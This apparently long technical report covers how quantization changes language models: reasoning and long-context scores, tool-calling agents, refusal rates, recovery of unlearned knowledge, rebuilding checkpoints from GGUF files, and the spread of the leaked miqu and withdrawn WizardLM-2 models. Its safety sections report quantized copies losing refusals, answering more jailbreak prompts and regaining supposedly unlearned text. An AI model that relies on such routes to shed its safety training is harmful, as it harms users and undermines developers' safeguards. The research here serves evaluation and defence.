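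| Test | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Points lost at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (math of mixed difficulty) | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.5 | 49.3 | 44.8 | 6.7 |
| AIME (competition math) | 55.8 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 8.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 63.6 | 60.1 | 54.0 | 9.6 |
| Average | 71.9 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 5.3 |

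As with Unsloth's copy of Gemma 4, scores on the easier math tests barely fell. The AIME set has 120 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the 8.3-point drop is not conclusive by itself. But other models show the same pattern. At 3 bits, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen lost 15 points on AIME. The 32-billion-parameter version lost about 10, although its average over the five tests fell by only 3.2.

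Losses at 4 bits were much smaller. With the better of two methods, the average fell by 1.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

Qwen's QwQ-32B lost about 15 points on AIME when quantized to 3 bits, more than DeepSeek's model of the same size. Qwen trained QwQ with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving practice problems, while DeepSeek trained its model on another model's written solutions. Liu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes a model more sensitive to rounding, but they compared only one model of each kind.

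The 4-bit copies wrote about as much as the originals, while the 3-bit copies tended to write more, especially the smallest ones. Giving a quantized model more room to reason improved its score less than it improved the original's. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In up to 52% of failures, the quantized model had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. Rounding changed the predictions most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often start a new line of reasoning. Unquantized models also abandon correct answers, so rounding did not cause all of these failures.

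Even so, the 3-bit versions of both 32-billion-parameter models scored around 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the 16-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model, which also takes up about 14.5 GB.

### Long inputs

In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. They also tested long outputs, such as biographies and short stories.

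The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than 1 point on average across all tasks. At 4 bits, AWQ lowered them by 1.8 points, GPTQ by 2.7, and NF4 by 6.9. NF4, a format from the bitsandbytes library, is the default 4-bit option in some Hugging Face software, so many people use it without choosing it.

The largest losses were on tests where the model must find a few facts hidden in a long text. The losses grew with the length of the text, averaging 23 points at 128,000 tokens for the worst method.

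Models of similar size reacted very differently. On a multilingual version of the search test, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with NF4, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6. Across all tasks, Llama 3.1 70B lost 32 points with NF4, while the 8B version gained 0.6. Neither the number of bits nor the size of the model can explain this. Something about Llama 3.1 70B must make it work poorly with NF4, and a test with short questions would not reveal the problem.

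In one test, models had to judge claims about whole books. The 16-bit models scored only about 30%, and guessing would earn 25%, so the quantized copies' scores had little room to fall and their losses looked mild. One 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B still fell by 11.1 points on this test, though it did not decline similarly on the search tests.

Much of Llama 3.1 70B's drop in factual accuracy with NF4 came from the model declining to answer rather than making more false statements. When asked for biographies, it gave no checkable facts in 29% of its answers at 16 bits and in 52% with NF4, and the test counts such answers as errors.

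Mekala and colleagues did not test any GGUF files, so their results don't show that a Q4_K_M file would fail on long documents. The results are still a reason to test such a file on long documents before relying on it.

### Languages other than English

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio et al., 2024) was the first broad study of quantization across languages, covering four models of 8 to 103 billion parameters and up to 23 languages. Quantization hurt performance more in other languages than in English, and most in languages with non-Latin scripts. Human raters also noticed more damage than automatic scores showed.

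Later results are only partly consistent with earlier ones. In the multilingual search test by Mekala and colleagues, which covered 26 languages, English scores fell by 2.1 to 4.6 points with the 4-bit methods. NF4 lowered scores by 14 points in other widely written languages, but by only 8.4 in a group of languages with less text online (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil). Languages in non-Latin scripts did slightly worse than those in Latin scripts with GPTQ, but better with NF4. At 8 bits, no language group's score changed by more than 2 points.

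The test closest to the files that llama.cpp users download is *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025), which used K-quants of Llama 3.3 70B made with importance matrices from English and from other languages. On translated benchmark questions, the English matrices did not disproportionately reduce performance in other languages, and matrices from those languages did not significantly improve it. This suggests that speakers of other languages don't need a specially calibrated file, at least for a large model. But the scoring was automatic, so a copy that gives correct answers in stilted Polish could still score well.

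### Why small errors matter more in long tasks

An agent may need dozens of steps to finish its work. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and one mistake ruins everything. The chance of finishing is then

p⁵⁰

If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))⁵⁰

| Success per step | Whole task, no repairs | Whole task, 90% of mistakes repaired |
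|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 99.5% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| 99.0% | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 98.0% | 36.4% | 90.5% |

How much quantization harms an agent depends heavily on whether the agent can repair failed steps. If quantization lowers the success rate per step from 99.5% to 99.0%, few benchmarks would detect the change. Yet the agent's chance of finishing the task falls by 17 percentage points without repairs, compared with only 2.4 points with them.

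### Agents that call tools

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, found a case where second tries concealed the damage. They tested six Gemma and Qwen models on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. The score for completed tasks did not change significantly at 4 bits in any of ten combinations of model and subject area. But when the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 handled telecom customers, it made far more mistakes along the way:

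| Gemma 4 31B, telecom | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Share of calls to tools the agent doesn't have | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Conversations that ended because of too many errors | 5 of 456 | 46 of 456 |

The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, which usually left the agent enough chances to recover. When Jang and colleagues rescored the same conversations with a limit of two failed calls, the 4-bit copy fell 16.7 points behind. That gap is a projection, because they did not run new conversations under the stricter limit.

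The 4-bit copy confused the agent's role with the customer's more often than the 16-bit model did, but almost all of its mistakes were ones that the 16-bit model also made. Of the 24 nonexistent tools that the agent tried to call, 23 were actions that only the customer could take, such as switching on airplane mode. When the software listed the available tools after each failed call, the error rate fell to 2.9% and the 4-bit score rose to 71.3%.

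This was the only case of large damage. In one other combination, the rate of such calls rose significantly, but only from 0.26% to 1.21%. The newer Qwen3.6 models rarely called nonexistent tools at either 16 or 4 bits. A developer can therefore learn something about the risk by counting the original model's mistakes before quantizing it. This check is imperfect, since a second Gemma model made just as many mistakes at 16 bits but got only slightly worse.

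Quantization can also change how an agent solves problems. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave coding agents 115 competition problems and a tool for running their programs, and repeated the test three times. The 16-bit version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 17 problems without using the tool and 10 with it. The 4-bit AWQ version solved none without using the tool and 25 with it. The totals are nearly equal, but the 4-bit agent would be of little use where it couldn't run code. Mistral's Devstral used the tool less after quantization, trying it on 21% to 27% of problems at 4 bits, compared with 42% at 16 bits.

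Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but their test could easily have missed a real loss. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, solved only 13.9% of the problems at 16 bits and 10.7% when quantized with AWQ. If that difference is real, the quantized copy solves almost a quarter fewer problems than the original.

Below 3 bits, ordinary K-quants seem to stop working as agents. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three Polish models on 67 tool-calling tasks, most of them with instructions in Polish:

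| Model | Tasks completed at Q3_K_M | Tasks completed at Q2_K |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| PLLuM 8B | 22.4% | 1.5% |

The largest model completed 54 tasks (80.6%) at 8 bits. It kept most of its ability down to 3 bits and lost it below that. The 2-bit Bielik 11B mostly failed by making up an answer at the first step without calling the tools it needed, while the 7-billion-parameter model wrote thousands of tokens and never finished properly. A program that checks only for runaway output would miss Bielik's made-up answers.

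A flaw in the answer key had earlier made the collapse appear one step higher, between 4 and 3 bits. Some correct answers had awkward decimals, such as 7.76, so a model that sensibly rounded an intermediate result got no credit. Prejzner rebuilt the questions so that such rounding no longer affected the answer, and the difference between 4 and 3 bits became too small to distinguish from chance.

The threshold is probably not the same for all formats, since Kim's 2.0-bit NariQ file still worked as a coding agent.

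### Refusals and harmful answers

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. Most capability benchmarks don't test refusals, so a quantized copy can score well on these benchmarks and still respond differently from the original model to harmful requests.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, measured refusals in copies of six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the largest change in refusals, in either direction, with another language model judging the answers.

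| Format | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 16.4 points |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 51.4 points |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 56.8 points |

GGUF files at 4 bits or more hardly changed, but some AWQ and GPTQ copies lost most of their refusals. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, a direct count of refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while measured text quality stayed about the same or improved.

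These quality measures mostly compare wording with a reference text, which is much weaker evidence than a test of ability. One of these scores rose by more than 8 points for two copies of Llama 3.2 1B. Rounding should not improve a model that much, so the copies and their baseline may have differed in some other way, such as the prompt format. The result is still a good reason to test refusals directly, but it doesn't show that AWQ and GPTQ generally remove them.

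Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller changes in opposite directions. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, mainly in the default 4-bit format of Apple's MLX software.

- Qwen2.5 3B gave more harmful answers in a stress test designed to weaken refusals. An automatic judge put the increase at 6.2 points, from 18.0% to 24.2%. Human labels put it at 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error.
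- Llama 3.2 3B became less compliant. It answered 45.0% of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around refusals) at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits.
- Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

The 4-bit copy of Llama also refused a larger number of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. No model changed significantly at 8 bits. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Llama changed significantly as a Q4_K_M file, which agrees with Kadadekar's results for that format.

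Kaya replaced the rounding errors in Qwen2.5 and Llama with random errors of equal size to test whether any error of that size would have the same effect. Across six random versions of each model, refusal rates rose in some and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error seemed to reverse the effect, though neither reversed version differed significantly from its original. The direction of the change therefore depends on the particular errors a conversion makes, so two 4-bit files of the same model can differ in how often they refuse.

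This also makes the change hard to predict from other measurements. With quantization errors at half their real size, the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama answered had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Its predictions of ordinary text had barely changed, so a perplexity test would probably have missed the drop.

A single answer is even less reliable evidence. In the stress test, the 8-bit copies' answers switched between harmful and harmless on 3% to 10% of prompts, while the overall rate of harmful answers stayed about the same. So a screenshot of a quantized model answering one dangerous question doesn't show that quantization weakened its safety training.

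### Why some safeguards hold better than others

*QuantiBias* (2026) reports that models still refused openly harmful requests as precision fell, but showed more social bias in open-ended writing. It explains the difference by how firmly the model makes each choice. Let m be the gap between the scores of the preferred response and its closest rival, and let σ be the typical size of the disturbance from rounding. If the disturbance follows a bell curve, the chance that the choice flips is

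Φ(−m / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Removing one bit roughly doubles σ. A choice with m = 4σ then goes from a 0.003% chance of flipping to 2.3%, while one with m = σ goes from 16% to 31%. Safety training probably creates wide gaps for plain requests to do harm, but subtler choices have narrower ones.

The same idea explains why Gemma's 4-bit copy mostly repeated mistakes the original sometimes made. It doesn't explain the direction of the changes Kaya found, because it treats rounding as random noise.

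Users can also quantize the KV cache, the model's stored intermediate results, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of harmful test requests with a 16-bit cache, 65.0% with a 4-bit cache and 34.7% with a 2-bit cache.

### Accidental drift and deliberate removal

A quantized file may refuse less than the developer's model because someone fine-tuned the model before quantizing it. If tests show that the 16-bit version the file was made from already refuses less than the developer's original, rounding is not the main cause.

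Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), further training on a general collection of instructions and answers made models less safe. The effect was much smaller when the models trained on answers they had written themselves, so the new content seems to matter more than the training process. A version fine-tuned for medicine or fiction may therefore have lost some of its refusals before it was quantized.

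Other publishers remove refusals on purpose and often advertise the result, as with the altered QwQ-32B-Preview that mradermacher converted in 2024. Kaya notes that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training directly. A shift of a few points at 4 bits therefore gives little extra help to someone who wants a model without refusals. It matters more to a company that tests the 16-bit model, ships a 4-bit copy and assumes the two behave alike.

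Deliberate tampering that takes effect only after quantization is a separate danger, and ordinary drift is not evidence of it.

### Knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as a copyrighted book or someone's personal data, without harming its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding the model's weights can undo it.

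One experiment used a model trained on the Harry Potter novels. The model was given the beginnings of passages, and its continuations were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched the books. The table shows the results for one common unlearning method.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
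| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

At full precision, the model appeared to have completely unlearned the books, but its 4-bit copy recovered most of their text without further training on them. Across the unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Quantizing with GPTQ or AWQ gave results similar to plain rounding.

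This happens because unlearning changes the weights only slightly. Developers keep the changes small so that the model doesn't lose other abilities, but a quantized weight changes only if its new value rounds to a different integer. With the 4-bit step of 0.05 from the earlier example, a change of 0.0005 moves about one weight in 100 to a different integer. With the 8-bit step of about 0.003, it moves about one in six. Most weights in the 4-bit copy are therefore the same as they would be without unlearning.

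*QUAIL* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument, in which unlearning fails if most weights change by less than half a quantization step. The condition is approximate because a weight near a rounding boundary can cross it after a tiny change.

Rounding also undid some of the damage from unlearning. In a similar experiment with BBC news articles, the same method had lowered the model's score from 55.2 to 23.1 on knowledge it was supposed to keep. Rounding to 4 bits raised the score to 45.8. This supports the explanation, since rounding seems to have erased both the good and bad effects of unlearning.

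Zhang and colleagues tried larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most closely tied to the unwanted knowledge. With the method in the table, the score for copied text was then 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. However, larger changes can do more damage to the model's other abilities. With another method, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

Several later methods also try to make unlearning survive quantization. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) freeze the original weights and put the changes into a small add-on, where they are large enough to survive 4-bit rounding. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) change only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

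Some of these methods still work well after quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of unlearned knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score for remembering facts in the news articles from 19.4 to 28.8. A score of 28.8 is not a clear sign of remaining knowledge, because the model that Zhang and colleagues trained without those articles scored 33.1 on the same kind of test.

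Researchers now use 4-bit rounding as a standard check on unlearning. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, counts a higher score after rounding as recovered knowledge only if scores on comparable control questions don't rise by a similar amount.

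## What can be rebuilt from a quantized copy

If a 4-bit GGUF file were the only surviving copy of a model, people could expand it into a 16-bit checkpoint, run it in research software, fine-tune it and make new quantized versions. The rebuilt model would score nearly as well as the original on most tests, but nobody could recover the exact original weights from the file.

### Expanding a file to 16 bits

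Dequantization computes each weight from its stored integer and scale, and saves the results as 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers. A Q4_K_M file of Llama 3.1 8B grows from 4.9 GB to about 16 GB when saved at 16 bits. Apart from tiny numerical differences, the larger file makes the same predictions as the 4-bit one.

In the earlier Q4_0 example, the first weight was 0.31 and was restored as 0.30. Any original weight between 0.275 and 0.325 would have produced the same integer, so the original value can't be determined from the file.

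A second quantized file of the same model can narrow the range of possible values for an original weight. Suppose the weight is 0.174. A file with steps of 0.05 stores it as 3, which covers 0.125 to 0.175. Another file with steps of 0.047 stores it as 4, which covers 0.1645 to 0.2115. Someone with both files knows the weight lies between 0.1645 and 0.175. A much coarser second file would usually help less.

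The rest of the checkpoint is easier to rebuild, because a GGUF file also holds the tokenizer, the settings and usually the chat template. Someone still has to undo the renaming and reordering of the tensors, and some parts may be missing. For example, Unsloth removed the prediction head, which only speeds up generation, from its Qwen3.8-27B files of 8.37 GB and smaller, saving about 500 MB. Unsloth offers the head as a separate download.

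### GGUF files in Transformers

Hugging Face's Transformers library can do the reverse conversion for many architectures. Version 4.41.0 introduced this in May 2024, according to PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face Transformers, 이제 GGUF 가중치도 지원하여 바로 불러와 실행 가능* (2026), a Korean summary of the library's GGUF support. Users only had to name the GGUF file. But the library expanded every weight while loading, so the smaller file saved no memory. The Q4_K_M file of Qwen3.5-4B takes 2.74 GB, and the 16-bit version takes 8.42 GB. The library's documentation page *GGUF* describes expansion to 32-bit numbers, which would take about 17 GB for this model, though users can choose 16 bits instead.

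The documentation presents this feature as a way to train a model further. Afterwards, the user can save the model as a normal checkpoint and convert it back to GGUF with llama.cpp's script. Supported architectures include Llama, Mistral, Qwen2 and Falcon. For an unsupported one, someone would first have to write the reverse conversion.

An update that Sun announced in September 2026 lets Transformers keep the weights compressed and compute with them using routines from ggml. At first this worked only for Qwen3.5 models on Macs with Apple silicon, and users had to install a development version of the library. PyTorchKR reports that Transformers generated text almost as fast as llama.cpp on a MacBook Pro with an M2 Max chip. Hugging Face's *GGUF kernels* lists versions of the routines for NVIDIA GPUs, so support for more hardware seems likely.

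### Quantizing a second time

llama-quantize normally refuses to quantize a file that someone has already quantized. Users can override this with the option `--allow-requantize`, but llama.cpp's guide warns that it "can severely reduce quality" compared with starting from 16 or 32 bits. The guide gives the same warning for every starting format and no measurements. The arithmetic suggests that the starting format makes a large difference.

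The second rounding adds its own error to the first. If the two errors are unrelated, their variances add up:

total error variance ≈ Δ₁²/12 + Δ₂²/12

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the step widths in the first and second files. The table gives estimates for a new 4-bit file, compared with one made directly from 16 bits. The estimates follow from the earlier rule that each extra bit cuts the error variance to about a quarter.

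| Starting file | Extra error variance | Equivalent loss of precision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.4% | 0.003 bits |
| 6 bits | 6% | 0.04 bits |
| 5 bits | 25% | 0.16 bits |
| 4 bits, with different steps | 100% | 0.5 bits |

A Q8_0 file is therefore almost as good a source for making smaller versions as the 16-bit model. Converting the eight-weight block from the earlier example to Q8_0 and then to Q4_0 gives the same eight integers as converting it directly to Q4_0. In a whole model, about 1.6% of the weights would get a different integer. These weights lie almost halfway between two steps, so either integer is about equally accurate. Someone who wants to archive a model and make smaller versions later could keep the Q8_0 file and save nearly half the space.

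Going from one 4-bit format to another does more damage because their steps don't line up. The file with steps of 0.05 stores the earlier weight of 0.174 as 3, which restores to 0.15. Converting that value to steps of 0.047 gives 3 again, which restores to 0.141, an error of 0.033. Converting the original weight directly would have given 4, which restores to 0.188, an error of 0.014.

A second conversion can be harmless if its quantization steps line up with those of the first. In an expanded Q4_0 file, the weight with the largest magnitude in each block is still −8 times the scale, so the basic Q4_0 routine finds practically the same scale and the same integers as before. Using a different format or searching again for better scales usually breaks this match.

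llama.cpp's guide also recommends `--leave-output-tensor`, which copies the output tensor without rounding it again and so preserves its higher precision.

### Training on top of a 4-bit model

People can fine-tune an expanded copy like any other 16-bit model, but large models need a great deal of memory for this. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, showed that the model can stay in 4 bits during training. Their method freezes the quantized weights and trains two small matrices beside each large one. With X as the layer's input and W as its frozen weights, the layer computes

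output = XW + sXAB

where A and B are the added matrices and s is a fixed number. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. A could then have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and B 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. The shared dimension of 8 is called the rank. During training, the program temporarily expands W to 16 bits for each calculation but adjusts only A and B.

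Ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes more than 780 GB of GPU memory, or 12 bytes per weight, because the program must store several working values for every weight it adjusts. QLoRA needs less than 48 GB, which fits on a single professional GPU. The 4-bit weights take up about 34 GB of that.

Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of LLaMA on two instruction datasets and tested them on MMLU. The average score was 53.0 with a 16-bit base model and 53.1 with a base model in NF4, the 4-bit format they had designed for this purpose. Individual NF4 scores ranged from 1.3 points below the corresponding 16-bit score to 1.4 points above it. A simpler 4-bit format averaged 52.2, so the choice of format matters here too.

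The comparison with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, covers only smaller models, the largest being T5-11B, an older model with 11 billion parameters. On a test of following instructions, it scored 62.0 after full fine-tuning, 60.7 with added matrices on a 16-bit base, and 60.9 with QLoRA. The small gap therefore seems to come from training so few parameters, not from the 4-bit base.

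Dettmers and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can fully recover the performance lost to quantization. Their conclusion is about test scores, and the original weights remain lost. Rounding changes nearly all of the 16.8 million weights in the example, and 65,536 numbers cannot reverse so many separate errors. If the errors are random, the best possible rank-8 correction removes less than 1% of the total squared error, and the best rank-64 correction removes about 6%. Training probably teaches the model to work around its rounding errors on the kinds of text it trains on, so an ability that the text never uses may stay as damaged as before.

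Some later methods, such as LoftQ and ApiQ, set the rounded weights and the starting values of the added matrices together. *LowRA* (2025), which extends this kind of training to models below 2 bits per weight, describes both. They need the original weights, so they can't help someone who has only a finished quantized file.

The usual QLoRA software starts from a 16-bit checkpoint and rounds it to NF4. Someone with only a GGUF file has to expand it to 16 bits first, so the conversion to NF4 rounds the weights a second time. By the estimate above, rounding twice instead of once adds almost no error with a Q8_0 file but roughly doubles the error variance with a 4-bit file. Someone with enough memory can avoid the second rounding by training on the expanded 16-bit model.

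QLoRA also works with reinforcement learning. *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes using it with a rank of 8 and making larger adjustments at each training step so that the model could learn despite rounding errors. The publisher can keep the trained matrices in a small separate file or merge them into the weights. Rounding the merged model to 4 bits again may erase some of the smaller changes, as happens with unlearning.

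A 4-bit copy can be a good basis for a new model. Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to make the chatbot Guanaco, whose 65-billion-parameter version took 24 hours to train on one GPU. In 2023, GPT-4 rated that version's answers to 80 prompts at 99.3% of the level of ChatGPT's, plus or minus 4.4 points. Publishers of quantized files now invite this kind of reuse. Unsloth encouraged others to make fine-tunes with its Qwen3.8-27B files when it released them in August 2026.

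### miqu-1-70b

In January 2024, an anonymous user called miqudev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model of unknown origin to Hugging Face as *miqu-1-70b*. The repository contained GGUF files in Q2_K (25.5 GB), Q4_K_M (41.4 GB) and Q5_K_M (48.8 GB), but no 16-bit version. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the model spread through the message board 4chan and matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best open model, in most early tests by users.

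On January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made that model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so that the company could start working with a few customers quickly.

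By then, a user called 152334H had already converted the leaked 5-bit version to 16 bits, publishing the result on January 30 as miqu-1-70b-sf. It is about 138 GB, nearly three times the size of the leaked file. According to its description, which also appears on Hugging Face's *miqu 1 70b sf GPTQ*, its tensor shapes "have been rotated less wrongly" than in an earlier attempt by the user alpindale. Both users had the weights, but arranging them correctly took more than one try. The sample code uses the tokenizer from a public copy of Llama 2, which works because miqu is descended from that model.

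The expanded copy did well on the Open LLM Leaderboard. *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a hosting company's page for the model, lists an average of 76.6, with 75.5 on MMLU and 67.7 on GSM8K. The model's Hugging Face page lists 73.0 on a set of school science questions. These scores reflect the 5-bit model from which the copy was expanded. Without scores for the 16-bit original, nobody outside Mistral can calculate how much of its ability the leaked file retained, though results for other 5-bit files suggest the loss was small.

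Other people then built on the expanded copy:

- Senku-70B is a fine-tuned version. Its page on Hugging Face lists a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The publisher also offered the changes separately from the merged model, to save bandwidth.
- miqu-1-103b repeats some of the model's layers to make a network of 120 layers, as Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* explains.
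- miquliz-120b alternates groups of miqu's layers with layers from another 70-billion-parameter model, for a total of 137, according to Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF*.

People quantized these models again and republished them. The weights in a GGUF file of miqu-1-103b had gone from 16 bits to 5, back to 16 and down again. The GPTQ version of the expanded copy has a similar history. If it uses 4 bits, as most GPTQ files do, then by the estimate above it has about 25% more error variance than a version made from Mistral's original.

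Mistral's public response was mild. The user arthurmensch, apparently its chief executive, proposed a change titled "Might consider attribution" to the leaked repository's page, and miqudev accepted it. Another user asked in *Ethical issue(s)* on Hugging Face for the repository to be removed, but it was still online in April 2025.

The case is good evidence that a 5-bit file of a 70-billion-parameter model is enough to rebuild a useful checkpoint and derive a family of new models from it. These derivatives came from the most precise of the three leaked files, so the case doesn't show that a 2-bit file would be enough.

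### WizardLM-2

Researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024. Its largest version was a fine-tuned copy of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. Within hours, Microsoft removed the model from GitHub and Hugging Face. The team apologized the next day in a statement quoted by Android Authority: "We accidentally missed an item required in the model release process". The missing item was toxicity testing, which the team said it was completing quickly.

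Microsoft required its internal Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before anyone published it. The board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent content, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft takes down AI model published by Beijing-based researchers*, which quotes a report by The Information.

The withdrawal came too late to stop the model from spreading. 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test* reported that several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to the same two sites. The hosting company OctoAI had already put it online for customers under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI then ran its own toxicity tests and published them in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

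Alpindale, who had made the earlier expanded copy of miqu, was among those who republished the model. The upload's page, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, keeps Microsoft's original announcement and links to a copy of the 7-billion-parameter version. The page was still online in July 2026, more than two years after Microsoft withdrew the model.

The WizardLM-2 case shows that deleting a model's original repository leaves other people's copies untouched, and that such copies can appear within a few hours. 404 Media concluded that nobody could effectively remove the model from the internet any more, but the case is weaker evidence of what a determined effort to remove the copies would achieve. It is unclear whether Microsoft ever asked anyone to take them down, because the company declined to comment to 404 Media.

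WizardLM-2 also doesn't show how well people can rebuild a model from a quantized file, because users of alpindale's copy didn't have to rebuild anything. The copy is an ordinary checkpoint that standard server software can load.

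## How many copies circulate and how independent they are

The number of copies of a model depends on what counts as a copy. One publisher can put twenty files on a page, and thousands of people can each download one of them. People count at least five different things, often without saying which.

| Level | What counts as one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| File version | One size or format of the model | A Q4_K_M file, even if it comes in several parts |
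| Repository | One model page with its files | bartowski's page for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Publisher | One account or company | bartowski |
| Hosting site | One service that stores files for download | Hugging Face |
| File on a private disk | One saved file that no hosting site controls | The same Q4_K_M file on someone's laptop |

Anyone can look up the first three for a given model on Hugging Face, at least roughly. Hosting sites are harder to list. Nobody counts the files on private disks, although these matter most to whether a model can ever disappear.

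### Counting the copies of one model

Pages on Hugging Face include a "model tree" that links each repository to its parent, using labels that publishers supply. The page for GaiaNet's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-GGUF*, one of many conversions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, shows 268 quantized repositories with the same parent. The page is undated, but the count is probably from late 2024.

A list of GGUF repositories on Hugging Face from early December 2024 gives a file count for one of them, bartowski's repository for this model, which held 23 quantized GGUF files and one at 32 bits. If each of the other 267 repositories held at least one file, there were at least 291 file versions. At an average of eight files per repository, there would have been more than 2,000. There were at most 268 publishers, and probably fewer, because some accounts put each format in a separate repository.

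Only minimum counts are available for Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026. The five publishers with files online in the first two days had at least 63 GGUF versions between them. At least ten Hugging Face accounts have published quantized copies or reserved space for them, including those five, Qwen itself, huginnfork, FriendliAI and the small accounts aj9o9 and Chungulus.

Counts based on labels miss some copies. mila-llm's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* is a 4-bit copy, and basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* offers 4-bit and 8-bit files for Macs, but the model tree lists both among its 2,934 fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned models also have quantized copies, which are one generation further down the tree and not included in the 268.

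Other repositories inflate the count because they contain nothing yet, such as those that huginnfork reserved for Qwen3.8-27B before its release.

The site is growing fast. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on February 28, 2026, about 27% of them less than six months old. Most repositories attract almost no attention. Of the 967,002 older repositories with at least 300 MiB of files, only 66,909 had two or more likes.

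Downloads are similarly uneven. tensorblock's *meta-llama-3.1-8b-GGUF*, a conversion of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, had 61 downloads in a month, and GaiaNet's repository had 160. bartowski's had 10.6 million, a count that normally covers 30 days. A list of 268 repositories is therefore a poor guide to how many of them people use.

### How much of the traffic is quantized

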